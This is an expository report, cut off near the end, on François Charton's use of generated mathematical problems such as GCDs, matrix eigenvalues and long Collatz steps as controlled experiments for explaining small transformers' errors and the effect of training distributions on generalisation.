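# François Charton's "maths for transformers": mathematical tasks as controlled experiments on language models

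## Why study language models on mathematical problems?

François Charton trains small language models on mathematical problems, sometimes to solve the problems and sometimes to find out how the models learn. A language model is a computer program that takes in a sequence of symbols and computes which symbols should follow; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on very large ones. Charton first tried machine learning on mathematics in 2019, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. He joined Meta the same year and worked at FAIR, its research laboratory. He has since left for Axiom Math, a startup that works on AI for mathematics. He also belongs to the École des Ponts, a French engineering school, and his slides for a June 2026 talk, *Axplorer* (2026), list both affiliations.

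In the autumn of 2023, Charton gave the same talk in New York, at Harvard and in Sydney. In the Harvard abstract, *Transformers for maths, and maths for transformers* (2023), he made three claims about transformers, the neural network architecture behind current language models. He said that when he trains a transformer on mathematics, he can explain its predictions, and that the trained model does not confabulate (his word for hallucinating, or giving a wrong output unrelated to the correct answer). He also said that choosing the training distribution carefully, meaning the probabilities with which he samples the training problems, makes the model more accurate and more robust. He offered one example from linear algebra and one from integer arithmetic in support. In the New York version, *Transformers for Maths, and Maths for Transformers* (2023), he also called mathematical problems a benchmark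 for understanding transformers.

Charton's work has two different aims. "Transformers for maths" means using models to get mathematical results, such as predicting integer sequences or computing quantities that physicists need for particle collisions. "Maths for transformers" means using mathematics to study the models. Charton made this distinction in a 2025 lecture, *AI for maths and maths for AI*. He wants to discover new mathematics with AI, and he wants to use mathematics to understand how AI models learn and maybe how to improve them. This report is about the second aim, and Charton's web page lists five papers on it under "Maths for understanding AI".

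The two projects call for different kinds of problems. In the early years, according to Quanta Magazine, Charton and a handful of others gave their models problems with known solutions, just to see whether the techniques worked. Such problems disappoint a mathematician hoping for a discovery, but someone studying the model needs the known solutions to check every output.

### How an experiment works

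Charton treats a mathematical problem as a text to translate. In his 2024 slides, *Transformers for bootstrapped amplitudes*, "the recipe" is to generate many problems with their solutions, write both as sentences in some language, train a transformer to translate the problems into the solutions, and test it on problems held out of training. He adds that the training stage involves no mathematics.

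The transformer's inventors built it for translation in 2017. The kind that Charton uses has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the input as a sequence of tokens. A token is one symbol that a model reads or writes, typically a word or a piece of a word in a chatbot and usually a digit in Charton's experiments. The encoder turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through several layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between positions in the sequence, and then a small conventional neural network processes each vector. The decoder writes the output one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already written.

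The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers, the largest integer that divides both, is a good first example. In *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023), Charton draws pairs of integers at random between 1 and one million. He writes each integer as a plus sign followed by its digits in some base. For 160 and 120, whose GCD is 40, the base-10 input is the eight tokens + 1 6 0 + 1 2 0, and the correct output is + 4 0. In base 30, 160 is 5 × 30 + 10, so its digits are 5 and 10, where "10" is a single token. Since 120 is 4 × 30 + 0 and 40 is 1 × 30 + 10, the input is + 5 10 + 4 0, and the correct output is + 1 10.

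| Base | Input: 160 and 120 | Output: 40 | Input length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | + 1 2 2 2 1 + 1 1 1 1 0 | + 1 1 1 1 | 12 |
| 6 | + 4 2 4 + 3 2 0 | + 1 0 4 | 8 |
| 10 | + 1 6 0 + 1 2 0 | + 4 0 | 8 |
| 30 | + 5 10 + 4 0 | + 1 10 | 6 |

Writing numbers in a small base takes few different tokens but makes long sequences, which are harder to learn. The base also determines which divisors can be read from the last digit. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2, 5 or 10. In base 30, it also shows whether the number is divisible by 3, 6, 15 or 30. For example, 120 ends in 0 in base 30, so it is divisible by 30, while 160 ends in the digit 10, so it is divisible by 10 but not by 3. None of this is built into the model. Before training, the token "10" is an arbitrary label, no more related to "9" or "11" than to the plus sign.

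Training is supervised, meaning that every training problem comes with its correct answer. At each position of the answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible token. The model's penalty, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, summed over the positions. Suppose the answer is 40 and, ignoring the sign, the model gives "4" a probability of 0.5 at the first position and "0" a probability of 0.9 at the second. The penalty is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.9, or about 0.80. It would be zero if both probabilities were 1. After each batch of problems (256 in the GCD experiments), an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to lower the penalty. This process repeats over millions of problems.

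In his slides *Transformers for mathematical discovery*, Charton describes this penalty, cross-entropy, as "a glorified Hamming distance". The Hamming distance is the number of places in which two sequences differ. By that measure, 41 and 90 are equally good guesses for 40, since each has one wrong digit, and 39 is worse because both its digits are wrong. The penalty does not account for size or divisibility, so if the trained model's answers respect some mathematical property, the model must have learned it from the examples.

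The mathematics is also useful in testing. After every 300,000 training examples, Charton runs the GCD model on 100,000 new random pairs and counts the exact answers. That count can overstate the model's ability because small GCDs are so common. Cesàro showed in 1883 that two random integers have GCD k with probability 6/(π²k²). This is about 61% for k = 1, so a model that always answered "1" would be right about 61% of the time. Only about six pairs in 100,000 have a GCD of 100.

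Charton therefore builds another test set, with about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100. To make a pair with GCD k, he draws two integers that have no common divisor above 1 and multiplies both by k. He then reports the number of correct GCDs, which is how many of the 100 values the model predicts correctly. The model that always answers "1" scores 1 out of 100.

### What generated problems offer

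Text from the web is poor material for experiments. It contains partial copies of sentences, paragraphs and sometimes whole documents, so nobody can say exactly how often a model has processed a given fact. Charton and Julia Kempe, a researcher at New York University and Meta, give this as a limitation of earlier studies of repetition in language models in *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024). With generated problems, the experimenter sets the frequency of every example, and can repeat some examples or favour small numbers over large ones without changing anything else. Charton's later results on sampling and repetition depend on this control.

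He can also run many experiments. The GCD models have four layers and train on a single graphics card. For *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025), Charton and the mathematician Ashvni Narayanan trained 56 models on the same function, one for each base from 2 to 57. Hardly anyone could train a large language model that many times to test a hunch about how numbers are written. If two of the 56 models differ, the cause is either the base or chance in the training run, and further runs can show which.

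Mathematical tasks also make it easier to rule out memorization. When a chatbot answers a test question correctly, the question may have been in its training text. But two integers up to a million make 10¹² possible pairs, and a long GCD training run of 300 million examples covers about 0.03% of them. Charton and Narayanan also trained on some 300 million examples, using odd integers up to 10¹². There are 5 × 10¹¹ of these, so about 60 numbers in a test set of 100,000 would also appear in the training data by chance, far too few to matter. They still draw a new test set at every round, which Charton calls "ceinture et bretelles" (belt and braces) in his slides *Mathematical discovery*.

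All this rules out recall of whole examples. It doesn't rule out shortcuts, as the model that always answers "1" shows, and a task with few possible answers allows many of them. Charton and Narayanan note that in earlier work, including their own, learning a function with few outcomes amounts to sorting inputs into a small number of classes. They therefore chose a harder function, based on the Collatz sequence, in which one halves an even number and replaces an odd number n by (3n + 1)/2. Their function, the long Collatz step, maps an odd integer to a later odd integer in its sequence. Over the first 50 million odd integers, it takes 23.5 million different values.

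Mathematical answers are also easy to check. An integer answer is right or wrong, and no human has to judge it. For problems in real numbers, Charton accepts answers within a tolerance. For example, he counts a predicted matrix inverse as correct if its product with the original matrix is within 5% of the identity matrix.

The advantage Charton relies on most is that mathematicians already understand these problems, so he has some idea of what to look for. If a model answers 20 for a pair whose GCD is 40, the answer is wrong, but 20 divides both numbers, which suggests that the model has learned part of the structure. An answer of 37 would not suggest this. When a chatbot writes a wrong sentence, we rarely have a theory we can use to describe how it is wrong.

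This sets Charton somewhat apart from researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained models arrive at their outputs. Most earlier interpretability work on arithmetic examines the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Charton gave a talk in the 2023 seminar series *Mathematical Challenges in AI* at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute. An earlier speaker in the series, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, had announced a lecture on this kind of work, reverse-engineering tiny models trained on modular addition. Charton mostly leaves the weights alone. He feeds in selected inputs and looks for a rule that accounts for the outputs. This takes less work, and the method is the same however large the model is. But such a rule describes only what the model computes, not how, because two networks that work quite differently inside could follow the same rule.

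### Three beliefs about transformers

Charton first made the case at length in *What is my math transformer doing?* (2022), as a reply to three common complaints. The first is that transformers are black boxes, and nobody can tell whether a model has learned the concepts behind a problem or merely interpolates between memorised examples. The second is that they cannot assess whether their results are correct, and sometimes hallucinate absurd solutions where a sensible method would stay "roughly right" or report failure. The third is that they are brittle. A model that does well on problems like those in its training data may fail on problems sampled differently, so how the training data is generated limits what the model can do.

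In the 2023 talks, Charton answers the first two of these complaints by analysing the errors of trained models, and the last by changing the matrices he trains on. A single small transformer with explicable errors is a counterexample if the complaints are about transformers in general, but a model that has only processed matrices provides very little evidence about chatbots. Charton draws a similar distinction in the abstract of a Copenhagen seminar, *Language models in maths and theoretical physics*, where he contrasts large language models, which people criticise for hallucination, with "math transformers", whose errors often have mathematical reasons.

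His ambitions for the method have nevertheless grown. In 2022 he concluded that mathematical problems could be frameworks for understanding transformers. In 2025 Charton and Narayanan wrote of using them to understand, explain and perhaps improve language models. In the *Mathematical discovery* slides, from his time at Axiom, Charton asks, but does not answer, whether well-understood problems can be "the new toolbox for AI interpretability research".

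Charton was motivated partly by how bad language models were at arithmetic. In slides from late 2025, he notes that the original ChatGPT could multiply only if one of the numbers had at most three digits, and that the limit had since risen to five. Long addition worked only with special help, such as making the model write out its intermediate steps. Charton and Narayanan found these limits "all the more shocking" because transformers had by then learned symbolic integration and helped to solve old problems in combinatorics.

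General models have since improved greatly. In *Le Jour où… « L'IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »* (2026), the mathematician Gabriel Peyré lists among the results of that autumn an OpenAI model's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that Anthropic obtained with its system Claude. Controlled experiments are still useful because the experimenter knows the problem and controls the examples, and because greater mathematical ability doesn't make a model easier to explain.

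## Can a model's right and wrong answers be explained?

The right and wrong answers of the small models that Charton trains can mostly be explained. He argued this using three tasks between 2022 and 2025, and in each, most errors follow from something mathematicians already knew about the problem.

### Diagonalising matrices

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and the stretching factor is its eigenvalue. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) maps the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) as it is, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. These two eigenvectors are at right angles, and every symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles. Diagonalising a symmetric matrix means finding such a set.

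In 2022 Charton trained a transformer to diagonalise symmetric 5×5 matrices. For a matrix M, the model outputs five eigenvalues and a matrix H whose columns should be eigenvectors of length 1. If both are right, the product HᵀMH has the eigenvalues on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Charton counted an answer as correct if this held to within 5%.

The model was correct on 92.0% of 50,000 random test matrices. Its eigenvalues were within 1% of the true ones in 99.9% of cases, and the rows and columns of H had almost exactly length 1 in 98.9%. The errors were usually in the angles. In 90% of the failures, but only 0.5% of the successes, the angle between some pair of neighbouring rows or columns differed from a right angle by more than 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees).

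The condition number of a matrix, the most it stretches any vector divided by the least, measures this. It is 1 when the columns of H have length 1 and meet at right angles, and it grows as the angles between them move away from 90 degrees. Charton found that a threshold of 1.045 predicts whether the model's answer is right in 99.3% of cases. For two unit vectors in a plane, this is an angle of about 87.5 degrees.

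Wrong answers rarely consisted of five perpendicular vectors pointing in the wrong directions, which would have passed the threshold. Weaker models had the same strengths. A model for 6×6 matrices was correct only 43% of the time, but its eigenvalues were within 1% in 99.6% of cases.

Charton also trained a model to invert 5×5 matrices, and its errors have a simpler cause. The model passed his 5% test on the product with the original matrix in 89.0% of cases, but 98.2% of its predictions were within 5% of the true inverse. A prediction can be close to the true inverse and still fail the test on the product. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.001 has an inverse with entries 1 and 1,000. A prediction of 11 and 1,000 is off by only 10 in a total of 1,001, but multiplying it by the original matrix gives 11 and 1 instead of 1 and 1. This happens when the original matrix has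 a large condition number (here 1,000). Whether the condition number is below or above 62 correctly predicts the model's success or failure in 98.0% of cases, without running the model.

We learn less about transformers from the inversion result than from the diagonalisation result, because any method that gets inverses only roughly right would fail on the same matrices. Charton concluded that his models do not hallucinate absurd solutions. That fits nearly all the data, but 0.4% of the predicted inverses, about 200 matrices, were off by more than 25%.

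### Greatest common divisors

With the GCD, Charton could go further and predict the wrong answers themselves. When he trained on uniformly drawn pairs, three rules described almost everything the models did:

1. The model gives the same answer to almost all pairs (99.9%) that have the same GCD.
2. The GCDs it gets right are products of primes that divide the base, up to some power.
3. For any other GCD, it answers with the largest of its correct GCDs that divides the true one.

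In base 10, the GCDs the model predicts correctly are the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25, and 13 of these are no larger than 100. For example, the GCD of 45 and 60 is 15, which is not on the list, so the model answers 5, the largest number on the list that divides 15. It gives the same answer for every other pair with GCD 15.

The list follows from which divisors can be recognized from a number's last digits. In base 10, these include 5 but not 3. In base 2, the model only has to count the zeros at the end of each number. In binary, 8 and 12 are 1000 and 1100, so they share two final zeros and the model correctly answers 4.

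The wrong answer 5 is also the best guess. Suppose a model can tell that 5 divides both numbers, but that neither 2 nor 25 divides both. The GCD could then be 5, 15, 35 or 45, among others, and by Cesàro's formula 5 is nine times as common as 15. The cross-entropy penalty favours predicting 5 because it is the most common candidate.

Models learn GCDs in steps. Early in training, a base-30 model gets 17 of the GCDs up to 100 right. After about 15 million examples it learns 25, and with it 50, 75 and 100. Later it learns 8, along with 24, 40 and 72, and after nearly 200 million examples it learns 27 and 54, which brings the total to 27 GCDs. With large bases, the model can also learn primes that do not divide the base. In one base-1000 run, the loss stayed flat for some 30 million examples, and then accuracy on GCD 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within 1.5 million examples. The model soon learned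 nine new GCDs, each 3 times one it had already learned.

Charton compares this to a sieve. The model sorts pairs into classes by the divisors it can detect, and each new prime splits the existing classes into multiples and non-multiples. This method is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm, the standard one, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders. Charton got similar results with two older kinds of neural network, so the method isn't unique to transformers.

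| Base | Correct GCDs (out of 100) | Accuracy on random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 81.6% |
| 10 | 13 | 84.7% |
| 30 | 27 | 94.7% |
| 31 | 2 | 61.3% |
| 420 | 38 | 96.8% |

The base-30 model gets 94.7% of random pairs right but fails on 73 of the 100 GCDs. Both figures follow from the rules. Cesàro's formula gives the probability that a random pair has GCD k as 6/(π²k²), so the GCDs from 1 to 6 alone cover about 91% of random pairs, and the model gets all six right. Adding up the probabilities of all 27 correct GCDs gives 94.6%, almost exactly the measured accuracy.

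Charton's results show that a high score on random held-out problems can hide how little a model has learned. Model size made almost no difference in base 30, where a model with 714 million weights scored 93.4% and one with fewer than 300,000 scored 93.3%. Someone who saw only a score of 94.7% might think the model had nearly learned the task and try a bigger one.

### Long Collatz steps

The long Collatz step is a harder test because it contains two loops. The first starts with an odd number n and applies (3n + 1)/2 repeatedly until the result is even, which takes k steps. The second halves that result until it is odd, which takes k′ steps. For n = 11, the sequence is 11 → 17 → 26 → 13, so k = 2, k′ = 1 and the answer is 13.

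There is a formula for the answer. Replacing n by (3n + 1)/2 multiplies n + 1 by exactly 3/2, so the long Collatz successor of n is

κ(n) = ((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′.

For n = 11, this gives (9/4 × 12 − 1)/2 = 26/2 = 13. The calculation is difficult because k and k′ depend on n. In binary, k is the number of 1s at the end of n. For example, 11 is 1011, so k = 2. Charton and Narayanan proved that one can also find k′ by comparing the binary digits with a fixed pattern for each k. The last k + k′ + 1 binary digits determine both loop lengths.

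Accuracy across the 56 models ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, and the even bases did much better than most odd ones. The accuracies clustered around a few values, and models jumped from one of these values to the next during training. Models using different bases also failed on the same inputs. For example, the base-15 and base-17 models were both right or both wrong on 98% of 100,000 test numbers.

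The clusters correspond to binary endings. Each model is right on almost all numbers with certain endings and wrong on almost all the rest. Each ending belongs to one pair of loop lengths.

| Accuracy level | Newly learned (k, k′) | Binary endings | Share of odd numbers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | (1, 1) | 001 | 1/4 |
| 37.5% | (2, 1) | 1011 | 1/8 |
| 56.25% | (1, 2), (3, 1) | 1101, 00111 | 1/8 + 1/16 |
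| 71.9% | (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 00101, 10011, 101111 | 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/32 |

The base-3 model stopped at the first of these levels, the base-11 model at 37%, nine models at about 55%, and others, including base 27, at about 71%.

The correct answer is always odd, but a quarter of the base-27 model's answers were even, and these made up 88% of its errors. If the model were guessing, only about half of its errors would be even. Charton and Narayanan divided each wrong answer by the correct one and found that in about 70% of the failures in odd bases, the ratio was 2, 4, 8 or another small power of two, which means the model had halved too few times.

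For n = 5, the sequence is 5 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1, so k = 1, k′ = 3 and the correct answer is 1. A model that has learned only k′ = 1 for this k halves once and answers 4. One that has also learned k′ = 2 answers 2. In general, when k′ is too large for the model, it uses the largest k′ it has learned for that k. When k is too large, it usually uses the largest k it has learned, with k′ = 1. The even-base models make similar errors, but they have learned that answers are odd, so their answers tend to differ from the power of two by a small odd amount.

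Even the best models' rare errors are usually close to the correct value. The base-24 model made 243 errors in 100,000, and 84% of them were within 1%. In one case, eight of the ten digits were right and the two wrong ones were in the middle.

This is why Charton and Narayanan say that the models know more than they can tell. Charton's slides link the idea to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's "tacit knowledge". The phrase fits the power-of-two errors quite well, because anyone can repair them. The correct answer is odd, so we can halve the 4 until it becomes 1. In base 27, this would raise the share of correct answers from 71% to about 93%. Accuracy therefore understates what this model has learned, although it overstated what the GCD models had learned.

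They also conclude that models struggle with the loops, not the arithmetic. Once a model has learned a pair (k, k′), it computes the answer almost perfectly for every number with that pair. Later work supports this when there is enough training data. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers on a single Collatz step, n/2 or 3n + 1, which involves no loops. With enough data, models reached almost full accuracy in all six bases tested, all of them even. But with only a few thousand training numbers, models in bases 8 and 16 failed more often the further a carry could travel from digit to digit. Base 6, where each carry depends on a single digit, needed about 400 training numbers to reach 90% accuracy, while base 8 needed about 6,000. The arithmetic is therefore easy for models that train on hundreds of millions of examples.

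One of Charton and Narayanan's experiments complicates this explanation. They trained models to predict only k and k′, which should be easier because it leaves out the arithmetic. The odd-base models did worse, always answering k = k′ = 1 and staying at 25% accuracy. Charton and Narayanan suspect that the models get stuck on this answer because it gets at least one of the two numbers right 75% of the time.

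### Rules without the weights

Charton sometimes calls what his rules describe an "algorithm", but he does not examine the weights, so his evidence for any procedure inside the network is indirect. Work on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, shows what examining the weights can add. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied the weights of a small transformer trained on this task and found that the model represents numbers as angles and adds them with trigonometric identities. A list of correct sums would not have revealed this. Other researchers then found that transformers can learn two different procedures that give the same correct answers. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes both procedures, which are known as the "Clock" and the "Pizza".

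Charton and Narayanan call it "a mystery" how the odd-base Collatz models sort numbers by their binary endings. The last digit of a base-8 number determines its last three binary digits, but in base 3 every digit affects them. To test whether the models first convert the number to binary, Charton and Narayanan trained other models on base conversion alone. Those models learned it only when one base was a multiple of the other, and never from an odd base.

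Examining a model's internals does not always explain its answers. A common method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some quantity from the model's internal vectors. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that a probe could read the last three binary digits of a base-8 number perfectly from both a trained encoder and an untrained one, because the information was already in the input. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), probes read several steps of a textbook formula almost perfectly from a transformer, but that alone does not prove the model uses them. Gomezjurado Gonzalez tested only even bases, so the odd-base question remains open.

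### Do large language models fail in the same way?

Charton and Narayanan report that their rules cover 97% of errors on average and that their models "never hallucinate random solutions", though the "almost never" in their abstract fits the figures better. They say large language models differ because they learn what is plausible, which is a poor guide to truth in mathematics, while supervised models train on true statements. Charton is less sure in his slides, where he gives this explanation as a question, "Because of supervision?"

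In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a language model fitted to its training text will produce errors even if every statement in the text is true. They argue that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Where no pattern separates the two, as with birthdays, a model will get some wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect wrong answers on at least 20% of birthday questions. When the researchers asked a chatbot for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

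A better explanation for Charton's results is that in his problems, a rule connects the question to the answer. A model that has learned part of the rule can give an answer that is partly right, such as 5 when the correct answer is 15. A birthday doesn't follow from a name, so a wrong date can't come from a partly learned rule. If Charton trained a model on pairs of integers with arbitrary answers, its errors on new pairs would look random too, however carefully he supervised it.

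The two sides also use the word "hallucination" differently. Kalai and colleagues mean any plausible falsehood, whether or not it is related to the correct answer, so a model that confidently answers 5 when the GCD is 15 comes close to hallucinating. Charton's models have no way to answer "I don't know", and his tests would give no credit for it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that such scoring rewards large models for guessing.

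Some errors of large models do resemble those of Charton's models. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer, 1, can be worked out from the question alone. They suggest that the model fails partly because it receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. The choice of base similarly hides some divisors from a GCD model. A related model that spelled the word out first counted correctly. Charton's method has the best chance of working on a chatbot with questions like this.

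In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) looked directly for a link between small and large models. They trained small transformers on addition, multiplication, comparison and sorting, and found that the sorting models sometimes mixed up the digits of two numbers. Given 6589 and 6682, for example, such a model might output 6582 and 6689, neither of which was in the list. These models also trained only on correct answers, which counts against the idea that supervision prevents invention. However, the errors are not random, and the researchers added some chance by sampling the outputs instead of always taking the most likely digit.

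Zhao and colleagues then took 50 word problems that involve adding several numbers and lengthened each with up to six extra clauses. All ten open-source language models they tested became less accurate as the problems grew. A common error was to leave out a term or count it twice. They liken this to the mixing errors, but note that the similarity does not prove the mechanism is the same. The likeness is fairly loose, because dropping a number from a long sum differs from recombining the digits of two numbers. A longer problem also gives any method more chances to make a mistake.

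Zhao and colleagues cite a closer parallel, a study that found two mechanisms a large language model uses to add, one for the rough size of the sum and one for the last digit. A model that relied on both could get the beginning and end of a number right and the middle wrong, as Charton's base-24 model did. Nobody has shown that the base-24 model works this way, and finding out would mean examining its weights.

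## How does the choice of training problems change what a model learns?

In Charton's experiments, how well a transformer solves problems sampled differently from its training data depends on the training distribution. Models trained on some distributions fail on almost any such problem, while the same kind of model trained on others gets nearly everything right. Charton has found several distributions that work much better than the obvious choice, but no rule for finding them.

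### Eigenvalues

The usual way to make a random symmetric matrix is to draw its entries independently, apart from those that symmetry fixes, which gives a Wigner matrix. Its eigenvalues stay within a limited range, and a histogram of them over many matrices is roughly a semicircle. In 2022 Charton trained models to compute the eigenvalues of 5×5 Wigner matrices, and others to do the same for matrices whose eigenvalues follow six other distributions. He then tested each model on all seven kinds of matrix.

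Two of the distributions, the Gaussian (the bell curve) and the Laplace (which has a sharper peak and longer tails), occasionally produce very large eigenvalues. The last three kinds in the table have only positive eigenvalues. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Tested on | Trained on Wigner | Trained on uniform | Trained on Gaussian | Trained on Laplace | Trained on positive semicircle | Trained on positive Laplace | Trained on Marchenko–Pastur |
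|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wigner | 100 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 34 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gaussian | 36 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Laplace | 39 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Positive semicircle | 1 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Positive Laplace | 5 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 100 | 76 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | 0 | 2 | 99 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

The model trained on Wigner matrices scored 100% on Wigner matrices but only 0 to 39% on the other kinds, while the model trained on Laplace matrices scored 100% on all seven kinds. Even to reach 99% accuracy on Wigner matrices, a model needed fewer Gaussian examples (2.4 million) or Laplace examples (2.7 million) than Wigner examples (3.6 million). For 8×8 matrices, the Gaussian and Laplace models reached 99% on Wigner matrices within about 13 million examples, while the Wigner-trained model was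 still near zero after 36 million.

Charton used the larger matrices to argue against the idea that transformers merely interpolate between memorised examples. In Gaussian or Laplace training data, each eigenvalue is as likely to be negative as positive, so only about 0.4% of 8×8 matrices and 0.1% of 10×10 matrices have all positive eigenvalues. A model that interpolated would have few nearby examples when tested on such matrices. Yet the model trained on 8×8 Laplace matrices scored 100%, 100% and 97% on the three test sets with positive eigenvalues, and the 10×10 model scored 100%, 100% and 74%.

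This is good evidence that the models don't just look up near neighbours. But they did see all-positive matrices in training, about 144,000 of them (0.4% of 36 million examples). Models trained only on positive eigenvalues failed on the mixed test sets, scoring 4 or 5%, which is roughly the share of matrices there that happen to be all positive. The models can cope with a very different mix of familiar cases, which is a weaker ability than coping with a new kind of case.

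The Gaussian and Laplace distributions may work well because they contain more extreme cases, here large eigenvalues, but Charton's test of this idea on another task did not support it. The task was inverting symmetric 5×5 matrices, where the extreme cases are matrices with large condition numbers. Uniformly distributed eigenvalues produce the fewest of these. The highest tenth of condition numbers starts at 39 for uniform eigenvalues, about 100 for Laplace and about 5,300 for Marchenko–Pastur. The uniform-trained model should therefore have generalised worst, but it did about as well as the Gaussian and Laplace models. On Wigner matrices, for example, it scored 67%, against 62% for the Gaussian model and 65% for the Laplace model.

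This evidence led Charton to reject the explanation. Training on extreme cases does not always make a model robust. Large eigenvalues may still be what helps in the eigenvalue task, since the inversion experiment did not test that.

### Small numbers and rare answers

Charton's first GCD models trained on uniformly drawn pairs of numbers. About 90% of the numbers were above 100,000, and a pair like 6 and 9 almost never came up. Children learn arithmetic with small numbers first, so Charton then drew the two numbers (the operands) from a log-uniform distribution, in which one-digit numbers are as common as six-digit ones. Each number then has about a one-in-six chance of being below 10, so both are below 10 in about 3% of pairs. He still tested the models on uniformly drawn numbers.

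The best result rose from 38 correct GCDs, in base 420, to 73, in base 2401. The gain within a single base could be larger, as in base 2401, where uniform operands had given only 14.

He then changed the distribution of the outcomes, the GCDs, making the probability of GCD k proportional to 1/k instead of the usual 1/k², for k up to 100. This log-uniform distribution raises the share of training pairs with GCD 100 from about 6 to about 190 in 100,000, and lowers the share with GCD 1 from 61% to 19%. When both operands and outcomes were log-uniform, the best models got 91 of the 100 GCDs right and missed only the nine primes from 59 to 97.

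| Base | Uniform operands | Log-uniform operands | Log-uniform operands and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 48 | 65 |
| 420 | 38 | 59 | 88 |
| 1000 | 22 | 71 | 91 |
| 2401 | 14 | 73 | 89 |

Charton explains the first improvement by suggesting that the model memorises the easy pairs, as children memorise multiplication tables, and that this helps it learn the hard ones. He contrasts this with curriculum learning, where training moves from easy problems to hard ones and the model may forget what it learned first. Here the mix stays the same throughout training, so the model keeps seeing easy pairs.

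The results fit this explanation, but they also fit the idea that the model benefits from seeing many direct examples of divisibility by small numbers, whether or not it memorises anything. With log-uniform sampling, at least one of the numbers is below 10 in about 31% of pairs. Finding the greatest common divisor of 7 and 512,344, for example, only requires checking whether 7 divides 512,344.

Making rare GCDs more common helps, so Charton also tried making all GCDs equally common in base 10. One model's accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% after 266 epochs (of 300,000 examples each) to 6% an epoch later and 4% the epoch after that. Over the same epochs, the number of different GCDs it predicted correctly hardly changed.

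The model still sorted pairs into classes by the divisors it could detect and usually gave one answer for a whole class, but that answer kept changing. For pairs whose GCD is divisible by neither 2 nor 5, it was 1 at epoch 266, a mixture of 11 and 19 at epoch 267, then 73, then 7, then 13. When all GCDs are equally common in training, 1 is no better a guess for this class than any other GCD in it, so a small adjustment to the weights can replace one answer with another. Since most random pairs have GCD 1, accuracy jumps whenever the answer for this class is 1.

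In base 1000, even the description by classes stopped working. By epoch 400, the model was giving 18 different answers to pairs with GCD 1, none of them more than about 13% of the time. It still went on to get 95 of the 100 GCDs right, and models in some larger bases reached 99, more than with any other training distribution. But the 95-GCD model was right on only 43% of pairs with GCD 1, which alone produces errors on about a third of random pairs. Training on uniform outcomes therefore gives the best score if every GCD counts equally, but a poor one if the test pairs are random. The simple rules that had explained the answers of Charton's models also no longer applied.

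### Where balancing fails

Charton and Narayanan tried a similar change on the long Collatz step. Their models learn the common loop lengths first, so long loops might be hard only because they are rare. To test this, they trained new models on data in which k, the length of the first loop, was distributed uniformly or log-uniformly from 1 to 16. They left the length of the second loop alone and tested on ordinary odd numbers. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the 56 bases.

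| Base | Natural k | Log-uniform k | Uniform k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 89.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 27 | 71.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 25.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 54 | 90.3 | 97.3 | 89.6 |
| 50 | 89.5 | 87.2 | 49.3 |

Every odd-base model ended at or near zero accuracy. Among the even bases, log-uniform k raised accuracy in 12 and lowered it in 16, mostly by small amounts, while uniform k usually lowered it. Charton sums this up in his slides as "Disappointing results" and "Imbalance matters!"

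Charton and Narayanan suggest that odd-base models need the natural imbalance to learn at all. Part of the reason may be that they need many examples of the easiest case to get started. That case, numbers for which both loops have length 1, makes up a quarter of natural data but only 1 in 32 examples when k is uniform. This can't be the full explanation, because the odd-base models also failed with log-uniform k, where such numbers still make up about 15% of the data. The GCD models did well with a similar share (19%) of their easiest case.

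In 2022 Charton suggested that some training distributions might be good for a large class of problems. The Collatz runs make this doubtful for balancing. Balancing helped greatly with the GCD up to a point, but on the Collatz step it made models that had been working fail, so anyone who wants to use it on a new problem has to test it there. The runs are weaker evidence about small operands, because they changed the loop lengths but not the size of the starting numbers.

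There is some independent evidence that training on small operands helps. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) used Charton's sampling methods on a different problem, finding the remainder when aᵇ is divided by c. For example, 3⁴ is 81, which leaves 12 when divided by 23. They took a and b up to a million and c up to 100, and tested on data with balanced remainders.

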